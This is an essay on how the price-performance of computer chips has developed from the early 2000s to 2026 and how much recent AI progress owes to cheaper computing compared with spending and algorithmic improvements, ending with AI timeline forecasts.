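Within days, subscribers to extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list, were arguing over whether this was a slowdown in Moore's Law. Weisgerber (2004), in *A slow down in Moore's law?*, reminded them of Tuomi's view that the common versions of the law had never held. Clemmensen replied in the same thread that the original law was about the cost of a transistor, not speed. He suggested instead watching the cost of a bit of memory, which was still falling.

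Clemmensen was more worried about how manufacturers would print smaller features. They had planned to use a fluorine laser with calcium fluoride lenses, but the lenses were too hard to make, and the industry was hurriedly switching to immersion lithography. He called this the most serious "bobble" in the history of Moore's Law. It mattered little, since manufacturers kept introducing new feature sizes about every two years until 2014.

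He was right to use memory as a gauge. In the Korean export prices that Flamm cites, DRAM, the main type of computer memory, got 38% cheaper a year from 2005 to 2011, then about 2% more expensive a year over the next five years. The Economist (2004) reported that Intel's Craig Barrett expected Moore's Law to last another 10 to 15 years, because chips with several processors would keep getting faster. It lasted ten years, if measured by whether new feature sizes kept arriving every two years.

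### Flamm's study of Intel's chips

Having several processors on a chip helps only if the work can be divided among them. Flamm examined scores on the SPEC tests, which time a set of standard programs running one task at a time. On programs that mostly handle whole numbers, scores for Intel's desktop processors rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third a year until 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The doubling time lengthened from 18 months to about 29, and then to 53. Scores on programs heavy in decimal arithmetic rose somewhat faster in the last period, at 25% a year. Buyers with many separate jobs to run gained more than these rates suggest, because they could use the extra processors.

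To study prices, Flamm collected the lists that Intel published every month or two. He estimated statistically how much each feature, such as clock speed, cache or power use, added to the price of a chip. This gave him an index for the price of a fixed set of features:

| Period | Yearly change in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 – October 2001 | −73% | 6 months |
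| October 2001 – February 2004 | −50% | 12 months |
| February 2004 – January 2006 | −14% | 56 months |
| January 2006 – January 2009 | −37% | 18 months |
| January 2009 – November 2010 | −14% | 57 months |
| November 2010 – July 2014 | −3% | 24 years |

A simpler index, which follows each chip from one list to the next, has the same pattern. The official American index does too, though it fell faster than Flamm's between 2004 and 2006.

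Three other economists, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, thought the slowdown was an illusion. Intel had largely stopped cutting its list prices as chips aged, and they argued that from about 2006 it gave large customers private discounts on older chips instead. They therefore used only the list prices of recently introduced chips, which they considered realistic, and found that prices fell by about 40% a year both before and after 2008.

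Nobody outside the industry can see what Intel charges its largest customers, so Flamm tested the argument on shop prices. He compared list prices with what internet retailers charged for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010. Shop prices fell by about 0.6% for each month of a chip's age, beyond any change in the list price, and did so at the same rate before and after 2006. If Intel had started discounting old chips in 2006, that rate should have increased.

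This is good evidence against a change in 2006, but it has gaps. The shop prices end just as the slowest period in the table begins. Boxed processors, the kind that shops and small computer makers buy, were only about a fifth of Intel's sales, and Flamm acknowledged that large manufacturers might have had discounts that never reached the shops. The strongest support for a slowdown comes from outside Intel, where memory prices stopped falling at about the same time.

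Technology alone doesn't explain why prices fell only 3% a year. Intel gave its investors two incompatible histories of its manufacturing cost per transistor. In the 2012 version the cost fell ninefold between 2004 and 2012, and in the 2015 version only about fourfold. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting transistors on real chips to a theoretical measure of density. But even in the 2015 version, the cost per transistor fell at least 13% a year while prices hardly moved. Some of the new transistors may have added little speed. Intel had also begun a campaign in 2010 to raise its profit margins, at a time when AMD was too weak to undercut it. This lack of competition let Intel's prices fall more slowly than its costs, whereas competition in 2001 had pushed prices down faster than costs.

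### Graphics processors

By then the cheapest arithmetic came from graphics processors, or GPUs. These chips, originally designed to draw images on a screen, have many small arithmetic units that work at the same time. That design also suits neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying tables of numbers.

In *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), AI Impacts divided the theoretical speed of Nvidia and AMD graphics processors, and of a few similar chips, by their launch prices. The cheapest computing was getting ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, which means price-performance doubled every three to five years. Over the previous quarter of a century, a tenfold drop had taken about four years, or one doubling every 14 months. As a check, the group used archived copies of a website that ranks graphics processors by test score per dollar, and found that test scores per dollar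 near the top of the ranking doubled every 3.7 years.

The researchers were wary of this result. Their data showed no slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown appeared only when they compared those data with older records of different machines. Grace (2017), who wrote up the finding, added that recent prices were often much lower than the old trend predicted, which would be odd if progress had merely slowed. She suspected that a bad conversion between different measures of speed was to blame. One dataset in AI Impacts' earlier survey also showed price-performance still growing tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014.

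Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later made a similar estimate with more and better data. It found a doubling time of 2.5 years for all graphics processors and 2.1 years for those used for machine learning. The 2017 estimate was therefore probably too pessimistic, but both doubling times are still longer than the 14 months of the 1990s.

### What counts as an operation

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is less precise but takes less circuitry. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits. Neural networks work well with fewer digits, so chip designers added circuits called tensor cores, which multiply tables of short numbers quickly.

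Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is an example. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 LessWrong post, lists its price as $30,603 and its speed as 1,979 TFlops at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. A reader objected that these speeds apply only to "sparse" tables, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. With ordinary tables, the speeds are half as high. The same reader put the speed of the H100's general-purpose circuits at 51 or 67 TFlops, depending on the version. For the same chip at the same price, the advertised 8-bit speed is almost 60 times the higher of those two figures.

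A chart of price-performance can therefore rise steeply or gently depending on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout so that old and new chips are comparable, but this leaves out much of what designers have done for AI. Counting operations of any length equally would overstate progress, because each halving of precision would look like a doubling of speed. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* measures one format at a time. Its 2.3-year doubling time is for 16-bit speed per chip, not per dollar. The 32-bit trend is similar, and tensor cores and shorter formats add further gains.

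### AI chips from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's newest estimate multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. It covers 24 types of AI chip and weights each by quarterly spending on it. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, inflation-adjusted price-performance grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Given the scatter in the data, the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 years.

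Twelve quarters is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then by about 100% a year as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, took over the market. Price-performance in the last quarter was 2.5 times that in the first, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, slower than the fitted trend. A longer comparison supports the trend's faster rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016, a doubling about every 21 months.

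In these figures, Google's TPU v6e chip offers two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the GB300. Much of that advantage may come from pricing rather than technology. Google has its chips made for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what they cost Google, while the price other companies pay for Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's profit. A reader of the LessWrong post looked up Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2024 and found revenue of $61 billion and production costs of $17 billion, a gross margin of 72%. At a margin of 50%, close to what Intel expected in early 2001, the same chips would have cost 44% less, which equals about 17 months of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

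### Rising prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series stops just before a steep rise in prices. In February TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90% to 95% in one quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported in November that the price of a common memory chip had risen from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. That reversed about two and a half doublings of memory per dollar in eleven months. Memory makers' revenue from DRAM was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, although they shipped only about 4% more. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a forecast that prices would rise a further 10% to 15% in the last quarter of the year.

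Graphics processors contain memory, and Hively (2026) reported in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that their prices had soared too. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were falling back on the four-year-old H100, which also became more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that its hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Jeong (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the hourly rent on another market rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September.

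The rent for an H100 rose between August and September 2026, although the chip did the same work in both months. Someone who measured technical progress by that rent would have concluded that the technology had gone back almost six months. Treating Intel's price cuts of 2001 as a manufacturing advance is the same mistake. The 2026 increase came from a shortage of factory capacity, rather than the excess behind Intel's cuts, and Samsung, the largest memory maker, earned a record $80 billion in one quarter that year.

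The shortage affects anyone who needs to buy computing, whatever its cause. TechRadar reported that suppliers expected memory to stay scarce into 2028 or later. If prices stay high for that long, performance per dollar could stall for years even as chips keep improving. But new factories can end a shortage, so it is a poor reason to lower a forecast for the 2030s.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

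In May 2002 Finney wrote that without a new technology in production within ten years, Moore's Law would "fail (or at least hiccup)". It did not fail, as silicon transistors kept shrinking and Intel introduced its new feature size on schedule in 2012, but it did hiccup around the time he predicted. Companies that paid others to manufacture their chips complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper with the generation of about 2012. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation and kept their graphics processors on the previous one for five years. After 2014 Intel took about four years to reach its next feature size instead of two.

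Finney was wrong about the cause, since gates never shrank to 10 nanometres. Huck's prediction that money would run out first was closer. Flamm reports that the masks, or stencils, for printing one chip design cost up to $700,000 in 2001 and at least $10 million by 2014. In 2012 Intel told investors that by 2016 only three companies, including itself, would make enough logic chips to justify a leading-edge factory, but it overlooked a fourth, GlobalFoundries.

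Yudkowsky was right about all three steps he expected chipmakers to take if ordinary progress ended. They began putting more processors on each chip about seven years sooner than he expected, because heat became a problem long before 2012. Flash memory makers stopped shrinking cells and began stacking them. AI servers now hold many graphics processors with fast links between them, and those links add significantly to the cost, according to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*.

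Kurzweil's yearly doubling did not last. On his curve, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by late 2023. The LessWrong post lists an AMD gaming card from that year that did 21.5 TFlops for $270, so $1,000 bought about 8 × 10^13, which is 250 times less, or eight doublings short. Starting from the curve's value for 2001, the computing power that $1,000 bought doubled every 19 months on average.

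The post uses the same card to argue that Kurzweil's trend has continued "essentially unabated". On a graph that covers more than a century of exponential growth, a point can be a hundred times too low and still look close to the line. The post predicted roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030 if growth kept accelerating and a tenfold improvement if it did not. At Epoch AI's rate, seven years would bring a 16-fold improvement. One reader, a former chip designer, calculated from a list of record prices that computing became 100 times cheaper in the six years to 2003. The next hundredfold drop took nine years, and the one after that took eleven. The doubling time had grown from 11 months to 20, whereas Kurzweil expected it to shrink.

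### Eder's two prices

Eder had expected a TFlop to cost $30,000 in 2008 and $30 in 2023. At those prices, a machine as powerful as the brain would cost less than an engineer, on the low and high estimates of the brain's computing power respectively. No single price series covers the whole period, but Flamm's index of Intel's processor prices allows a rough check of the 2008 forecast. A TFlop cost $300,000 in January 2003, and if that price had fallen as fast as the index, it would have reached $30,000 around October 2008. The check is rough because processors made up less than a fifth of the cost of Eder's machines.

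On the same assumption, a TFlop would still have cost about $18,000 in the middle of 2014, and at 3% a year it would not have reached $30 for another two centuries. Graphics processors made the later date possible. At $30,603, the H100 works out as follows:

| How the speed is counted | TFlops | Cost per TFlop |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 | $457 |
| 16-bit, ordinary tables | 990 | $31 |
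| 16-bit, sparse tables (advertised) | 1,979 | $15 |
| 8-bit, sparse tables (advertised) | 3,958 | $8 |

The price is realistic, since Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023. Eder's forecast for that year was therefore almost exactly right for 16-bit arithmetic. But Eder was extrapolating from ordinary processors, which did arithmetic at higher precision on circuits that could run any program. The forecast was too low by a factor of 15 compared with the 32-bit figure.

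Eder's $300,000 also paid for complete computers, while $30,603 buys only the chip and its board. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real programs seldom reach them. In Eder's favour, a 2003 dollar was worth about $1.65 in 2023 dollars, and gaming cards were much cheaper than the H100 for 32-bit work. The AMD card cost under $13 per TFlop and Nvidia's RTX 4090 about $19, though neither price includes the rest of the computer.

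Reaching Eder's high estimate of 100,000 TFlops takes 101 H100s at 16-bit precision with dense matrices. These cost $3.1 million in 2023, slightly more than the $3 million budget. At 32-bit precision, it takes nearly 1,500 H100s, which cost about $46 million. At Epoch AI's rate of progress, requiring 32 bits instead of 16 means a delay of almost seven years.

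## How much later AI progress owed to cheaper computing

Eder's two thresholds covered only running a finished program. Companies now produce the program by training a neural network, which means adjusting the numbers inside it until it does well on a huge amount of data. Training requires a total number of operations rather than a particular speed, so a large cluster might perform 10^26 operations in a hundred days and a small one in ten years.

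### Spending, prices and algorithms

Two equations split the growth of AI training into its causes:

computing used = money spent × price-performance

effective computing = computing used × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that gets the same result from less computing. If better methods halve the computing a task needs, a training run can achieve what previously took a run twice its size.

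According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the group updated in November 2026, the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. The price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the three rates fit together well, although they cover different periods. For algorithms, the table uses an estimate of sixfold a year by Ho and colleagues, which the next part explains:

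| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on a training run | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 36% |
| Price-performance | 1.49 times | 0.6 | 12% |
| Algorithmic progress | 6 times | 2.6 | 52% |
| Effective computing | 31 times | 5.0 | 100% |

On these figures, cheaper computing supplied about one doubling in nine. Without counting algorithms, companies got three quarters of their extra computing by spending more and a quarter from lower prices. Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, because a $100 million training run would then cost $28 trillion after ten years.

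### How Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress

Researchers compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

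score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The capability of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, was 1.60, and that of GPT-5, on its high setting, was 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

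The next step was to separate better algorithms from bigger training runs:

capability = k × ln(computing used in training) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared large and small models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in a generation share the same methods. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

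By the same numbers, growth of 49% a year from cheaper chips adds 0.168 × ln 1.49, or about 0.07 units of capability, each year. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would have taken about 16 years to produce the 1.05-unit gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations imply that algorithms improved four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the result for the third generation but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no algorithmic progress, to 50.

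### Lower and higher estimates

Several other estimates are lower than sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, collects three of them. Epoch AI had earlier found that the computing needed for a given result halved every eight months. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. The third estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which studied the price of getting a given benchmark score out of a finished model. That price fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at openly available models and divided out the decline in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms. Aizcorbe had faced a similar problem with Intel's prices, which fell partly because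 of thinner margins.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training method and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested the results. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is probably too low for the leading companies, because the test runs used at most 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than the largest commercial runs, and left out everything after the first stage of training.

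At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly later developers can reproduce an ability already demonstrated. A commenter thought its method overstated this "catch-up" rate, but also thought threefold was too low. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train a new model on an older one's output. Ho and colleagues excluded such models for this reason.

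*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the figure at 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, with a margin of error from about twofold to 37-fold.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Computing needed halves every | Share of doublings from cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 13 months | 17% |
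| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 8 months | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 7 months | 14% |
| Amodei | 4 times | 6 months | 13% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 5 months | 12% |
| LessWrong post on catching up | 60 times | 2 months | 7% |

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 30, but under all of them cheaper computing accounts for between 7% and 17% of recent AI progress, much less than the forecasters of 2002 expected.

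### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Outsiders have to estimate how much computing most leading models used, but the companies that built them know. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. If these overestimates have grown over time, Epoch AI's fivefold trend is too steep and algorithms account for even more of the progress.

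However, Vladimir Nesov noted in the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that used more than 10^26. Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate for any model.

Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and following instructions. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures that separate the effects of the two stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, so ranking the models by text prediction alone would have wrongly put it above o1.

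Reinforcement learning also takes computing, so its gains depended partly on hardware. But the computing became so useful because of the new method, not because of a sudden drop in chip prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

Progress in pretraining then sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Chips did not improve seven times faster, but larger training runs, better methods or both could explain the change. OpenAI's published figures don't include how much computing each model used.

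### Cheap computing pays for better algorithms

The shares in the tables are calculated as if spending, prices and algorithms were independent, but researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas on computers, and cheaper computing lets them test more. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though a single training run mattered less than before. Companies also use computing for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

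Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts this into a formula that he took from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, software progress becomes 2^0.45 times as fast, a 37% increase. Ten years of chip improvement at 49% a year would give a laboratory 54 times as much computing for the same money. By this formula, that would make software progress six times as fast.

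Whitfill and colleagues add that ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. In their main model, algorithmic progress depends only on computing for experiments, and stays steady only if that computing keeps growing. Under this model, cheaper chips account for a quarter of algorithmic progress, because they supply a quarter of the growth in computing. This raises their share of total progress from 12% to 24%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress.

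Some algorithms also improve efficiency more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient. Someone who measures only the larger run will credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, although most of it depended on the extra computing. Davidson thinks this bias is small when companies measure their progress every few months, because their computing doesn't grow much in that time. The bias could be large over 20 years.

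In discussing their own result, Patel and Han also argue that better model designs may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Small experiments can't detect such a gain. Without those designs, companies could not have used all the computing they could afford.

### A modern training run at 2003 prices

Improvements in price-performance account for a small share of each year's growth, but they built up over two decades. Calculating what a modern training run would have cost in January 2003 gives an idea of how much they mattered. A TFlop then cost about $300,000, according to Eder's figures.

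Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It needs 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second, which is 11.6 million TFlops. At $300,000 each, the computers cost $3.5 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produced in a year. The owner could go on using them afterwards. If they last five years, the run's fair share of the cost is about an eighteenth, or $190 billion:

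| Operations in the training run | Cost of the computers, 2003 prices | Share for a 100-day run | Cost of the chips, 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $3.5 billion | $190 million | $360,000 |
| 10^25 | $350 billion | $19 billion | $36 million |
| 10^26 | $3.5 trillion | $190 billion | $360 million |
| 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra) | $33 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $3.4 billion |

The last column uses the H100's 16-bit speed and leaves out the rest of the computer. The costs in every column are for machines that always run at full speed, so real costs would be higher. The comparison also makes recent chips look somewhat better than it should, because Eder's processors did more precise arithmetic.

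A government could have paid for the top row, since the computers would have cost $3.5 billion, less than half of Intel's planned capital spending for 2001. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which implies that training a leading model that year took roughly 10^23 operations. The bottom row would have cost nearly three years of American output, more than anyone could have paid.

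Buying this much computing would have been even harder than the $3.5 trillion in the third row suggests. That sum would have bought about 6.5 billion processors of the kind Eder priced. At $125 each, the processors alone would have cost roughly $810 billion, equal to 24 years of Intel's sales at their record level. At 100 watts per computer, the machines would have drawn 650 gigawatts, the output of 650 large power stations.

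A stall in 2012, the date Finney feared, would have done less harm. On Eder's trend, a TFlop would have cost $4,700 by then. Computers for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $54 billion, and the run's share would have been $3 billion. A rich government, and perhaps a very large company, could have afforded that. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would have required $510 billion worth of computers.

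If computing prices had stayed frozen at 2003 levels, $10 billion would buy 2.9 × 10^23 operations in 100 days, about 350 times fewer than 10^26. Better algorithms could make up that difference in a little over three years if they improved sixfold a year, in five years if they improved threefold, and in nine years at Patel and Han's rate.

These delays are almost certainly too short, because all three rates come from a period when experiments were cheap and getting cheaper. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that a company's training runs use a tenth of its research computing. At that ratio, the experiments behind a $190 billion run would have cost another $1.7 trillion at 2003 prices. Researchers would have run far fewer experiments and found the better algorithms later or not at all. Methods that help only in large runs would have looked useless.

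### How forecasts treat slower growth in computing

Eder extended a single trend, price-performance, towards a fixed threshold. Cotra's 2020 forecast treated spending, hardware prices and algorithms separately. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, which is only 0.4 doublings, fewer than chips add now. Current forecasts give algorithms much more weight.

Some forecasters still use a threshold. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates when AI will be good enough at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states this requirement in terms of effective computing, so either better algorithms or more hardware can bring the date closer. They prefer to measure how much AI already speeds up programmers and extend that trend, and they no longer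 compare the machine with a brain.

Whitfill and colleagues asked what happens if computing grows more slowly. They used the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human professional an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

Computing for research also grew at a steady rate in those years. Whitfill and colleagues assume that more computing lengthens the time horizon both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that improve algorithms. From this they derive that halving the growth rate of computing, measured in doublings, also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a check, they compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with computing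 at a similar rate in both families, though it began to level off in the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes the final growth rate continues after that. It puts the arrival of an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of the 2029 suggested by the simple trend. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, delays are longer still, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

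The result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' labour, human or artificial, never makes up for a shortage of computing. This rules out an AI that speeds up its own improvement on a fixed amount of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is disputable. When they included a contribution from human researchers, halving the growth of computing slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labour alone makes little difference.

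In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a deliberate slowdown in which AI companies, from January 2027, limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the limit removes two doublings of research computing, about as much as chips gain in three and a half years at constant spending. This comparison covers only research, whereas a real chip stall would also make finished models more expensive to run.

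### A chip stall compared with other limits

In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, chips keep getting cheaper at their old rate and only spending slows. Their rule can also give a rough answer for a stall in price-performance. This table starts from the seven-month doubling time and uses Epoch AI's growth rates for spending and chips:

| What stops growing | Growth in computing per year | Time horizon doubles every | Ten doublings take |
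|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 times | 7 months | 6 years |
| Price-performance | 3.5 times | 9 months | 8 years |
| Spending | 1.49 times | 29 months | 24 years |

Ten doublings turn a time horizon of one hour into about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A stall in chip price-performance delays that by two years, and a freeze in spending delays it by 18 years. The spending freeze causes the longer delay because spending has lately doubled three times for every doubling of price-performance. Once companies reach the most they can spend, better chips become the main source of new computing, and a stall is then far more serious.

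The supply of chips sets a separate limit. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in training runs has grown fivefold a year, and it can outgrow the supply only if the runs take a larger share of the chips or last longer. If its growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, training runs would lose 43% of their yearly doublings, compared with 24% from a chip stall. More money would not help much in the short run, since buyers would mostly be bidding against each other.

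By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, and one of that size takes about two years to build. A company that can't get more electricity can still increase its computing by buying chips that do more operations per watt, but cheaper chips that are no more efficient don't help. Better chip technology usually improves both price and efficiency, so a stall in that technology would also make an electricity shortage worse.

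Better software can get more work out of the same hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from something other than more computing capacity.

### Current forecasts of human-level AI

AI capabilities have been improving faster since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's capability index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The best systems are not yet public. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index in November 2026, while Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4.

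AI has also begun to speed up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half if you count the extra research computing that Anthropic had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive.

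Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and both organisations remained very uncertain how to interpret it.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate as a reason to shorten their forecasts. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is narrower than human-level AI, but AI that good at research would probably soon develop the remaining abilities.

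The same group's earlier forecasts moved quickly in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their scenario *AI 2027* predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They also expected progress to slow as computing and staff grew more slowly, before accounting for AI's own contribution to research. Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. A forecast that moves this much in a year could easily be wrong by several years, but 2027 is a serious possibility because AI is already contributing to its own development.

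If human-level AI arrives in 2027, a stall in chip progress now would come too late to matter much. Better chips account for 0.6 of the roughly five doublings in effective computing each year. Over ten years they would add almost six doublings, and more if cheaper experiments also led to better algorithms.
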